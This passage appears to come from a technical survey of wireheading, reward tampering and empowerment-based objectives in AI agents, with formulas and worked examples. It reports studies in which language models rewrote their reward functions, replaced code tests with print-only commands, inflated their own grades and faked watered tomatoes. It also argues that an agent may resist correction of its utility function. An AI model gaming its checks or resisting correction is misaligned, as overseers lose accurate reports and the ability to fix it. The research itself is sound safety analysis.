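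The knowledge-seeking agent maximises $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with its history $h$. It tries to rule out as many environments as possible by some distant time. Suppose it starts with 16 equally likely environments, 8 of which contain a box. By using the box, it can learn at most that it is in one of those 8, which lowers $\rho(h)$ to 1/2. By watching the inner environment, it could rule out seven more and reach 1/16. Observations that the agent wrote itself give it no further information, so it has reason to leave the box alone most of the time. Ring and Orseau argue this informally for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

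They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But its utility function contains nothing that people want done, and it might take apart things they value to find out how they work. Its resistance to the box depends on this unusual goal, so it does not show designers how to protect a more useful one. (An empowerment-seeking agent's treatment of the box depends on whether it measures influence at its sensors or in the world.)

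In a second version of the model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Once the reward-seeking agent has set its reward to 1, only a change to its code can lower its score. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code. The reward-seeking agent can still watch the world for threats, because the box can change the reward while letting other information through. A goal-seeking agent may first look for somewhere safe to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Both agents already have reason to protect their ability to act, so an empowerment term would have little to correct.

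### Computing utility from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard proposed a repair in 2012, the model-based utility function. The agent calculates its utility in two steps. It first infers a model $m$ of the world from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then uses the model to estimate which state $s$ the world is in and applies a utility function $u$ to that state:

$$U(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h, m)\, u(s).$$

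Suppose the agent is losing a game of chess and programs the box to show a win. Its history now contains both the false picture and the action that produced it, so an accurate model still represents the game as lost. The picture therefore adds nothing to the agent's utility.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and the people close to him. He values both now, so he judges that future bad, however pleasant it might feel.

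The designers still have to write $u$, which is fairly easy for chess if they can read the position of the pieces from the agent's model. Everitt and Hutter point out that it may be very hard if the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret, or if the goal is as vague as making people happy.

The model can also be wrong. If a cleaning robot has never learned that objects continue to exist when it cannot see them, it can throw a blanket over a pile of rubbish and its model will represent the floor as clean. The robot is maximising a utility function over the world as it understands it, without trying to deceive itself, but the result is the same as if it had tampered with its camera.

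Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a good reply for errors that soon have obvious consequences. The error about the blanket is more persistent, because everything the robot sees afterwards is consistent with it. An agent that searches for the action with the highest estimated utility will also tend to find actions whose utility its model overestimates, so even rare errors of this kind can dominate its behaviour.

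### Learning the utility function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter try to spare designers the job of writing the utility function. In value reinforcement learning, a principal (a person or a program) judges the state of the world by a utility function that the agent does not know and sends a corresponding reward. The agent treats the reward as evidence about the function and tries to maximise the function itself. For an action $a$, it calculates

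$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s,r).$$

$B$ gives the agent's predictions about the resulting state $s$ and the reward $r$ it will observe. $C$ gives the agent's beliefs about which utility function $u$ is the true one.

This is not enough to prevent wireheading. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, $V(a)$ equals the expected reward, so the agent behaves exactly like a reward-maximiser. In their chess example, the agent can either keep the game level or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the principal values a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that the value is +1, with a level game worth 0 in both cases. The agent can create evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy by losing on purpose and fixing its reward sensor at +1. Only the less likely utility function gives +1 for a loss, so the agent then concludes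 that this function is the true one and that losing was worth 1.

Their solution is to allow an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every possible reward,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The left side is the probability that the agent will observe a reward of $r$, and the right side is the probability that the principal really values the state at $r$. If the agent lost and set its sensor to read +1, it would be certain to observe +1, but it believes there is only a one-third chance that a loss is worth +1. The two sides differ, so the agent is not allowed to take this action. It is allowed to lose without touching the sensor, but the expected value of that is $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, so it keeps the game level.

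Under this constraint, the formula simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. The agent can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you believe there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

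They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. A reward-maximiser always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint left the other agent only undistorted states to choose from. Both agents could move directly to any state, so the simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't show that an agent could learn this in a realistic world.

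Like empowerment, the method has the advantage that designers do not have to list the ways an agent might tamper. But they do have to supply the candidate utility functions and a starting probability for each, and those probabilities have to agree with the agent's reward predictions wherever nobody has tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating them from a few states known to be safe, and in their simulation two such states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten candidates. The agent still cannot learn the principal's real values if they are not among the candidates.

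Another difficulty is that one candidate utility function could be "whatever the sensor reads". It agrees with every possible reward, so no reward could count against it, and an agent that took it seriously would have a reason to tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest that it might do no harm if its starting probability is low enough. The constraint also relies on the agent's own predictions, so it can allow an action that the agent does not realise will distort its sensor. And the proof covers only one action followed by one reward, whereas the agents that people worry about act over long periods.

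### Judging a change of goals by the present goals

An agent might also change its utility function rather than its sensors. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can set its utility to 1 in every situation by entering a command instead of a move. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and the paper distinguishes three cases.

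Suppose playing well gives the agent 0.6 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so playing well forever is worth 6. After the change, the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by its old standard, for a total of 1. By its new standard, it would earn 1 per step, for a total of 10.

| Agent | Evaluates the future by | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | 10 | 6 |
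| Ignorant | Its present function, assuming it will go on playing well | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present function, allowing for its changed behaviour | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it could damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges the future by its present utility function. Eurisko, the program that kept shutting itself off, would have rejected its fatal change if it had judged it this way, because a night without discoveries was a poor result by its old rules, even if there were also no errors.

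The theorem does not show that the present utility function is good. A realistic agent with a mistaken function would resist its designers' attempts to correct that function. If the function was supposed to change as the agent learned more about people's values, the agent might disable its own learning to keep the function as it was. Critics of empowerment similarly object that an agent that values influence resists being switched off. Repairing the utility function does not avoid this kind of resistance, and it makes mistakes in the first version more serious.

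The proof also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that may settle for an action whose value is up to $\epsilon$ below the best. An agent that discounts the future barely notices a loss that is far enough away, so it may accept a change that ruins its later performance. After $t$ steps, the worst-case loss is

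$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent can gain at most 10 from any given point. The formula allows a loss of only 0.01 at the first step but all 10 by step 67. An error of the same size causes a loss of at most 0.2 if it is in the utility function and about 1.7 if it is in the agent's beliefs about the world, and neither loss grows over time. These are worst cases for an agent that can change anything about itself at any time, so a typical agent could do much better. They also give some reassurance about learned models, as long as the errors stay small.

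The theorem on self-modification does not address the delusion box. The realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but it might still rewrite the chess program to report wins. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems that need different solutions. Judging the future by the current reward function deals with tampering with the function. Tampering with the inputs requires something like Hibbard's approach, though they note that Hibbard explained how it solves the delusion box problem only in specific cases.

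They draw diagrams of what causes what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward, so a designer can look for designs without the dangerous paths. They combine several such designs to remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent becomes. An agent without the incentive could still tamper by mistake, and the guarantee that the incentive is gone holds only if the diagram correctly represents the system.

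### Language models that tamper with their scores

Experiments now show that trained systems can exploit both the function that scores them and the information that function receives. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases and after a course of training that might not arise naturally. Further training against gaming and for harmlessness did not eliminate the behaviour.

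*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) made tampering easier by giving a language model permission to edit the program that tested its code. During training, the model learned to replace the checks with commands that only printed text, so that any answer passed. Because the researchers granted this access deliberately, the experiment shows what a model can learn to do with it but provides little evidence of how often a model would get such access.

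When Africa and Ting let models grade their own work, the result depended on the task and the model. Llama-3.1-8B mostly abandoned its tasks. Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got 75% of arithmetic problems right, so a model can wirehead and still do its task. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

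The experiment closest to a delusion box is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which turns the grid worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text. In one of them, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and the hidden reward counts those that really are. The best possible scores are roughly 55 observed and 15 hidden.

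| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The gaps suggest that three of the models used the bucket. But the prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards, so a model could have used it without understanding what it was for. All four models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones now exist.

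Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on other grids, including one with a circular track whose tiles give a reward when crossed in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, while a model that completed laps would have scored about 50 on both. A bonus for less predictable choices did not stop this, and a larger bonus made the models' output incoherent. That bonus encourages variety in the words a model writes, which is different from rewarding influence over the world.

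None of these models resembles an agent trapped in a low-agency state. A model that has edited its tests can still write working code, and one stepping back and forth between two cells could still walk round the track. An empowerment term would therefore give them little reason to stop. A reward based on the hidden score would give them a reason, because they would earn nothing for only appearing to succeed.

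Metoyer's agents, which are small networks rather than language models, come closer to passive collapse. In a second task, none of the 20 agents with an action that reset their needs learned to succeed, while all 20 without it did. The agents with the reset were still fairly active. In the first task, they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, because they wandered about with their needs satisfied and never learned the rest of the task. Depending on the settings, they used the reset for 6% to 27% of their actions, compared with 14% for an agent acting at random.

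A repair like Hibbard's would probably have helped. If the reward had counted only relief that came from events in the world, the reset would have earned nothing. But the original objective already favoured solving the task, so a proof about which behaviour it rewards most would not have predicted the failure. The theorems on value learning and self-modification are such proofs, and an agent that learns by trial and error may not find the behaviour they describe.

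The clearest case of agents giving up their ability to act involved no tampering. On one of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so drowning early scores better than wandering for a long time. Most of the trained models headed for the water, which they seem to have mistaken for the goal. The reward on this grid correctly measured success, so it needed no repair. An empowerment term could have helped, because an agent can no longer influence anything once its episode has ended.

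## Whether an empowerment-seeking agent would deceive its own sensors

An agent that can inflate its reward may also be able to inflate an empowerment term added to its objective. The delusion box is a good test of this because it gives the agent full control over what it observes. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent with the box, but none sought empowerment, and the inventors of empowerment did not consider the box. The calculations below apply the published empowerment formula to the delusion box, and neither group reported them.

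### An agent that can write its own observations

Suppose each observation is an 8-bit number, so there are 256 possible observations. The agent in Ring and Orseau's model can program the box to output any of the 256 numbers, whatever is happening in the world. Its sensor-based empowerment is $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits, compared with 2.32 bits for an agent that can only walk one step on open floor.

Eight bits is also the most that an 8-bit sensor allows, so nothing the agent could build or learn in the real world would score higher. The box also removes the penalty for being trapped, because an agent in the locked cell normally has no empowerment but has 8 bits with a box.

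This reverses the earlier result for a mixed objective, where a weight above about 0.17 deterred the agent from entering the cell to tamper. If the cell contains a delusion box, tampering is worth $1 + 8\beta$ and honest work is still worth $0.6 + 2.32\beta$. Tampering is better by $0.4 + 5.68\beta$, an advantage that grows with the weight.

A longer horizon narrows the gap between the box and walking. Ten steps on open floor give 7.79 bits, and longer walks are capped by the sensor's 8-bit limit, just as the box is. But Klyubin and colleagues also allow a version of the measure that uses every sensor reading along the way, not only the last. Over ten steps, that version gives 80 bits for the box and 23.2 for walking.

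Under standard empowerment, the agent gets these bits by keeping the box within reach, even if it never switches the box on. If the box is available everywhere, as in Ring and Orseau's model, every place scores 8 bits, so the empowerment term gives the agent no reason to prefer one place over another. The agent's behaviour then depends on the reward, which it can set to the maximum.

The version by Leibfried and colleagues that rewards influence the agent actually exerts would also reward the agent for using the box. Suppose three of the eight bits carry the reward. The agent could hold those three at the maximum and vary the other five at random, for a bonus of 5 bits per step, more than twice what it could get by walking.

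Cannell describes milder versions of the problem in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. In a text environment, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would nearly maximise its sensor-based empowerment. For a 1,000-token message like the one earlier, the echo returns about 16,600 bits. An email program that answers "sent" to every message returns zero bits, although the messages might greatly change the world. In a 3D world, a mirror gives an agent similar control over what it sees. Cannell notes that people also find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality.

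The echo and the mirror both give the agent accurate sensor readings. An agent can therefore score well on sensor-based empowerment without deceiving itself, as long as it finds a short path from its outputs back to its inputs.

This follows from the original definition, which deliberately excluded any influence the agent could not perceive. Klyubin and colleagues write that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to places that offer more control or by modifying its sensors and actuators. They imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Evolution towards higher empowerment would preserve the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. If the animal had no flash and having eyes carried some disadvantage, evolution would remove the eyes. This might be sensible adaptation for an animal, but the formula counts a gain in empowerment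 from a rigged sensor the same as a gain from a better one.

The same weakness affects human empowerment when designers measure it at the person's senses, as Salge and Polani do. An AI could raise the measured value by giving the person a virtual reality headset that shows a world where everything responds to their movements.

### Measuring influence in the world instead

The usual fix is to measure the agent's influence on later states of the world, as its world model represents them. Cannell thinks this "largely avoids" the problem, because the agent's immediate inputs affect only part of the modelled state.

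Measuring empowerment over world states instead of sensor readings helps mainly by raising the maximum score for real influence. Suppose an agent in a large building can switch 20 lamps on or off within its horizon, but its 8-bit camera shows only the room it is in. Its sensor-based empowerment cannot exceed 8 bits, so a box in the cellar that gives it full control of the camera's input scores at least as well as access to all the lamps. A state-based measure gives 20 bits for the lamps, so the agent would lose empowerment by moving to the cellar if it could not control them from there.

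However, the delusion box is also part of the world. Everitt and Hutter include the function that distorts the agent's reward in the state of the environment. If the state includes the box's settings, the agent can influence the state by changing them. The table shows one-step empowerment in bits for a box with 256 settings, one for each observation. In one case the agent can use the box anywhere, and in the other only in the locked cell.

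| Measure | Box anywhere: floor | Box anywhere: cell | Box in cell: floor | Box in cell: cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-based | 8 | 8 | 2.32 | 8 |
| State-based, settings counted | 10.32 | 8 | 2.32 | 8 |
| State-based, settings left out | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |

When the agent can use the box anywhere, entering the cell again lowers its empowerment by 2.32 bits under the state-based measure, because the agent can combine any of five positions with any of 256 settings on the floor but can change only the settings once it is in the cell. When the box is only in the cell, counting its settings still gives the agent a reason to go there.

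Counting the box's programs as different states can make the problem much worse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which sets out Hibbard's repair, treats the box's program as a function from observations to observations. With 256 possible observations, there are $256^{256}$ such functions. A state-based measure that counts each function as a different state gives $256 \times 8 = 2{,}048$ bits, while a sensor-based measure still gives 8 bits because the agent sees only the function's output.

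Leaving the settings out works in both cases, and some current methods make this easy to specify. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer chooses a matrix $C$ that picks out the parts of the future state $X_t$ that count:

$$Y_t = C X_t.$$

Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to $Y_t$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the whole state counts. A designer could instead exclude the camera's readings and the box's settings. But the designer would have to recognise every part of the state that works like a box, including log files, spare memory and the agent's own notes. One attraction of empowerment was that it avoided the need for such a list. (Memory that nobody cares about is one example of a wider problem with influence over irrelevant details.)

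The world model can also be wrong. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent can only approximate its empowerment, and that the approximation depends on the quality of its model. For example, the lamp switch that misfires 10% of the time gives the agent 0.53 bits of control. If the agent programs the box to show a lamp that always responds correctly, and keeps training its model on those pictures, its estimate will rise towards 1 bit even though the real switch still misfires 10% of the time.

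Whether the agent has a reason to do this depends on which model it uses to evaluate the plan. An agent that judges the future by its present, accurate model expects to have 0.53 bits of control whatever the pictures show. If it instead expects credit for the amount of control calculated with its later model, it has a reason to corrupt that model. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between realistic and hedonistic agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning could favour corruption if designers calculate the bonus with the latest version of the model, because training would reinforce the behaviour that preceded the higher bonus.

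### Blindness and openness to the world

If an agent permanently fixes its observations to a single picture, its sensor-based empowerment falls to zero. But the agent can still move around and break things, so its state-based empowerment may not change at all, which would leave the failure undetected.

Whether it changes depends on what the calculation assumes the agent knows. Imagine two rooms with lamps that are wired in opposite ways, so that the left button turns the lamp on in one room and off in the other. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of control. If it doesn't know, and both rooms are equally likely, either button turns the lamp on half the time, and it has none. Salge and colleagues give the general rule:

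$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R).$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}$ is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about its current situation, $\mathfrak{E}(K)$ is that of one that recognises a partial context $K$, and $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ is that of one that knows the full state. Designers who want the term to discourage blindness should therefore calculate it from what the agent will know. Klyubin and colleagues use both this subjective version and an objective one that assumes access to the full state. The objective version is simpler to compute in a simulation, but it gives a blind agent the same score as one that can see.

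A more direct counterweight would be to value the world's influence on the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, however much it sees. For a particular agent and environment over the same stretch of time, they prove that

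$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le m,$$

where $\mathfrak{P}$ is plasticity. The limit $m$ depends on the length of the interaction and on the number of possible actions and observations. With 8-bit observations and at least as many actions, it is about 8 bits per step. Empowerment here means the influence this agent actually exerts. An agent that writes all 8 bits of each observation itself uses up the whole limit, which leaves the world no way to affect what it does.

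Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from it about the random process that drives the other lights. They suggest that designers should balance an agent's ability to learn from its observations with its ability to control them, though they do not propose this as a defence against wireheading.

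Maximising plasticity alone would create a different kind of collapse. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives the first method for maximising it. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent can enter a room where it moves freely or a room where every action sends it to a random cell, and it heads for the random room. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the agent ends up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

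A minimum level of plasticity would be safer than a bonus, but an agent could meet it and still wirehead. If it needed four bits of plasticity per step, it could hold constant the three bits that carry its reward and let the other five respond to the world. Those five bits could come from random noise, because plasticity does not require the information to be useful.

### Influence an agent has and influence it uses

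Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can still move and see after it has fixed its reward at the maximum. If it can also undo the change to its reward, its empowerment has not fallen.

By definition, empowerment does not depend on the agent's controller, the part that decides what to do. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating it to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A body therefore has the same empowerment whether its controller is wireheaded or honest. Salge and colleagues also stress that the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum that defines empowerment is different from the pattern an empowerment-driven agent follows.

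Standard empowerment can therefore deter wireheading only when wireheading reduces the agent's future influence. A robot that neglected its battery to enjoy its reward would lose influence when the battery ran out, so an empowerment term with a long enough horizon would give it a reason to recharge. The robot would then keep itself charged but still do no work for its owner.

Rewarding exercised influence would make such a robot busier, but it wouldn't make it more honest. Suppose honest work requires one particular action on half of all steps and lets the agent choose freely among five actions on the rest. Its average bonus is 1.16 bits, so honest work is worth $0.6 + 1.16\beta$. A wireheaded agent can choose at random among all five actions on every step, which is worth $1 + 2.32\beta$. Wireheading is therefore worth more at every weight $\beta$, and the gap grows as $\beta$ increases.

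The table summarises how standard empowerment treats several failures, assuming a horizon long enough to include the loss.

| What the agent does | Sensor-based | State-based |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | Penalised | Penalised |
| Shuts itself in a cell without a box | Penalised | Penalised |
| Permanently fixes everything it observes | Penalised | Penalised if it needs sight to control events |
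| Takes control of its own observations | Often rewarded | Rewarded if the box's settings count |
| Fixes its reward, reversibly, and keeps its body and senses | Not penalised | Not penalised |
| Stands idle in a good position | Not penalised | Not penalised |

Eurisko's shutdown belongs in the first row. The language models that graded their own work or rewrote their tests fit the fifth row better, because they could still have done the task.

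### Agents that are part of the world

All these calculations treat the agent as outside the world, sending actions in and receiving observations back. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game through a controller and a screen, and nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, is too small to hold a complete model of it, and has no sharp boundary where her inputs and outputs begin.

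Real agents are like Emmy, and Cannell bases several objections to empowerment on this. One is that somebody could unplug the wire that carries the agent's outputs. If the formula identifies the agent's actions with the contents of a particular memory location, the agent can still write any of its five commands there after the wire is out. A model that assumes commands always take effect would still put the agent's empowerment at 2.32 bits, even though its real influence is zero. The empowerment term is supposed to detect this kind of loss. Cannell concludes that the agent needs a model of itself in which an action is a predicted physical influence on the world.

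The self-model also has to determine which actions are possible. Cannell gives the example of a string of keystrokes, unknown to you, that would unlock a fortune in cryptocurrency. Suppose you could bring about 1,024 different outcomes with your own money and about a million with the fortune. The formula would give you 20 bits even before you learned the string, although you could use only 10. Learning it would not raise your score, so an agent that maximised this score would have no reason to look for the string. Erasing its own knowledge would not lower its score either, and that is another way for an agent to become helpless.

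Calculating empowerment from what the agent knows solves a simpler version of the problem. If you don't know the six-digit combination of a safe, every code has a one in a million chance of opening it, so your choice of code gives you no control. Once you know the combination, you can open the safe or leave it shut, which gives you 1 bit of empowerment. The cryptocurrency case is harder because public information determines which strings would work, but you lack the computing power to find one. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its information, and *Embedded Agency* lists reasoning without that assumption as an open problem.

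Other work restricts the set of actions directly. Abel and colleagues take the maximum over a chosen set of possible agents, and note that limits on computation or memory shrink this set and so reduce empowerment. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, "feasible empowerment" counts only the action sequences that fit within the agent's initial budget. An energy budget would exclude a journey that the battery couldn't support, but not typing the valuable string, which takes very little energy. To exclude that too, the budget would also have to include the computation needed to work out what to type.

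An agent that restricts the set of actions it counts too far has the opposite problem. An agent that predicted its own behaviour perfectly and counted only what it would actually do would have one possible future and zero empowerment. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem for an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for proofs about what will happen if it takes each one, and can end up taking the $5 because it has proved, by circular but valid reasoning, that taking the $10 would give it nothing. Empowerment avoids this by setting the agent's actions from outside, as an experimenter would. But nobody has settled which of those imagined actions are real options for an agent inside the world.

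Cannell replies that these objections matter little for AI safety, because even a human-level AI would have to overcome them to be useful. He adds that exact channel capacity is impossible to compute over long horizons anyway, and that practical approximations may reduce the problem of impossible actions.

The reply is fairly convincing about the unplugged wire. A robot that can't tell whether its commands reach its motors will fail at nearly everything, so its developers will have to fix the problem. The reply is less convincing about a general measure of influence, because an AI can predict the results of its actions without calculating how much influence it has. Byrnes makes a similar point in the comments on the essay. He says he has human-level intelligence and a concept of empowerment but no idea how someone could spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible.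 He would rather have people work out the formula themselves and teach it to the AI with many examples.

Cannell's reply does not address the delusion box, because an agent can understand the box perfectly and still gain from using it. Three of Ring and Orseau's four ideal planners use it. An AI with an excellent self-model would know that its box showed a false picture, but if its objective counted control over that picture as influence, this knowledge would only help it use the box more effectively. The reply also covers only powerful systems, whereas Metoyer's small networks and Eurisko failed at their tasks while far from having a realistic model of themselves.

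## What should count as an option

The settings of a delusion box can raise an empowerment score without being useful to anyone, and so can many options in ordinary surroundings. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an essay for the Agency Challenge research event, gives several examples. Someone could offer you endless ways to arrange the sand in a desert, or a million new ways to make yourself suffer. If you can't solve a Rubik's cube, you can reach any of its positions in principle but not on purpose. If three stars orbit one another chaotically, a small push now changes where they will be in the distant future, but you can't tell which push leads where.

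*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds two cases. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it. If someone nearby writes down everything an agent does, the agent's empowerment is at its maximum, even if nobody reads the notes.

The table gives the channel capacity in each case, with sizes assumed where the examples don't specify them. The capacities are calculated with exact knowledge of what each action leads to. The table also includes a choice among four rooms for comparison.

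| Case | Distinct outcomes | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms to walk into | 4 | 2 bits |
| Power switch for a million homes | 2 | 1 bit |
| Three stars, 1,024 possible pushes | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A million ways to suffer | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 20 grains of sand, each in one of two places | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Someone writing down ten digits you dictate | $10^{10}$ | 33.2 bits |
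| Rubik's cube | $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 65.2 bits |

The two cases that matter most to people have the lowest scores, so an AI that maximised a person's channel capacity would give them sand and puzzles before it opened a door for them.

### Counting outcomes

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu wanted to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and started from three assumptions. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom. Two items offer more freedom than either alone. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which offers more. They proved that ranking menus by their number of items is the only way to meet all three conditions.

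The last assumption causes the problem. A menu with only a train offers the same freedom as a menu with only a blue car, namely none. If a red car is added to both, the assumption requires that they still offer equal freedom, although a choice between a train and a car seems to offer more than a choice between two colours of car. Pattanaik and Xu took their result as a reason to question the assumptions.

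In a deterministic world, channel capacity ranks situations the same way as counting outcomes, but it does better when there is noise. Suppose tiny disturbances affect the three stars, so every push leads to each of the 1,024 outcomes equally often. All outcomes are still reachable, but the capacity falls from 10 bits to zero. The Rubik's cube has no noise, so its capacity stays at 65.2 bits however little the person holding it understands.

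The standard formula also has the agent fix all its actions in advance. Imagine that a lift stops at one of four floors at random. Each floor has a lamp and four buttons, and a different button works the lamp on each floor. A person who has to choose a button before the lift stops has 0.81 bits of control over the lamps. If they can look first, they have a full bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a closed-loop version of empowerment that allows for this:

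$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states give. The maximum is over all rules for choosing actions based on what has happened.

This version measures influence over the whole path, so it also handles a case that Turner and colleagues raised against the standard formula. In a small version of their example, an agent passes through one of two middle states and ends in one of two final states. In the first world, each middle state leads to only one of the final states. In the second, the agent can reach either final state from either middle state. In both worlds, the agent can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so standard empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But if the left middle state and the right final state each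 pay a reward of 1, the agent can collect both only in the second world. The first world has two possible paths and the second has four, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit in the first and 2 bits in the second.

Closed-loop empowerment does not help with the sand, suffering or cube examples, where the options are real but either worthless or out of practical reach.

### Averaging over many reward functions

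Turner and colleagues, whose theorem on power-seeking appeared earlier, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function $R$, and take the average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if its goal were $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

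Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. If it can move to any of $k$ states and stay there, it gets the best of $k$ random numbers, which averages $k/(k+1)$, so an agent that can choose among four rooms averages 0.8. In the example with the middle and final states, suppose the agent stays in the final state it reaches and $\gamma$ is 0.5. POWER is then about 0.62 in the first world and 0.67 in the second.

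With this distribution, a million arrangements of sand give 0.999999, and so do a million ways to suffer, because each new way to suffer is as likely as any room to have the highest reward. Designers could choose a distribution that gives every arrangement of sand the same reward and every kind of suffering a low one. The sand would then be worth 0.5, like being stuck in one state, and the suffering would add almost nothing to the four rooms. But that distribution would contain a good deal of information about what people value. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends heavily on the distribution, because a terminal state has the highest POWER if the only reward function in the distribution rewards that state.

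The Rubik's cube raises a different problem, because $V^*_R$ assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues discuss the same problem using a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

Their example is a fork in a road. The left branch leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The right branch leads to three, but reaching two of them requires one exact action each, out of an astronomically large number. For an agent that knows everything, the left branch is worth 2/3 and the right branch 3/4. For an agent that has not found the two special actions, the right branch is worth only 1/2, so that agent has more power on the left. Learning to solve the cube would likewise increase a person's power, even though the cube had not changed.

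### Uncertainty about future goals

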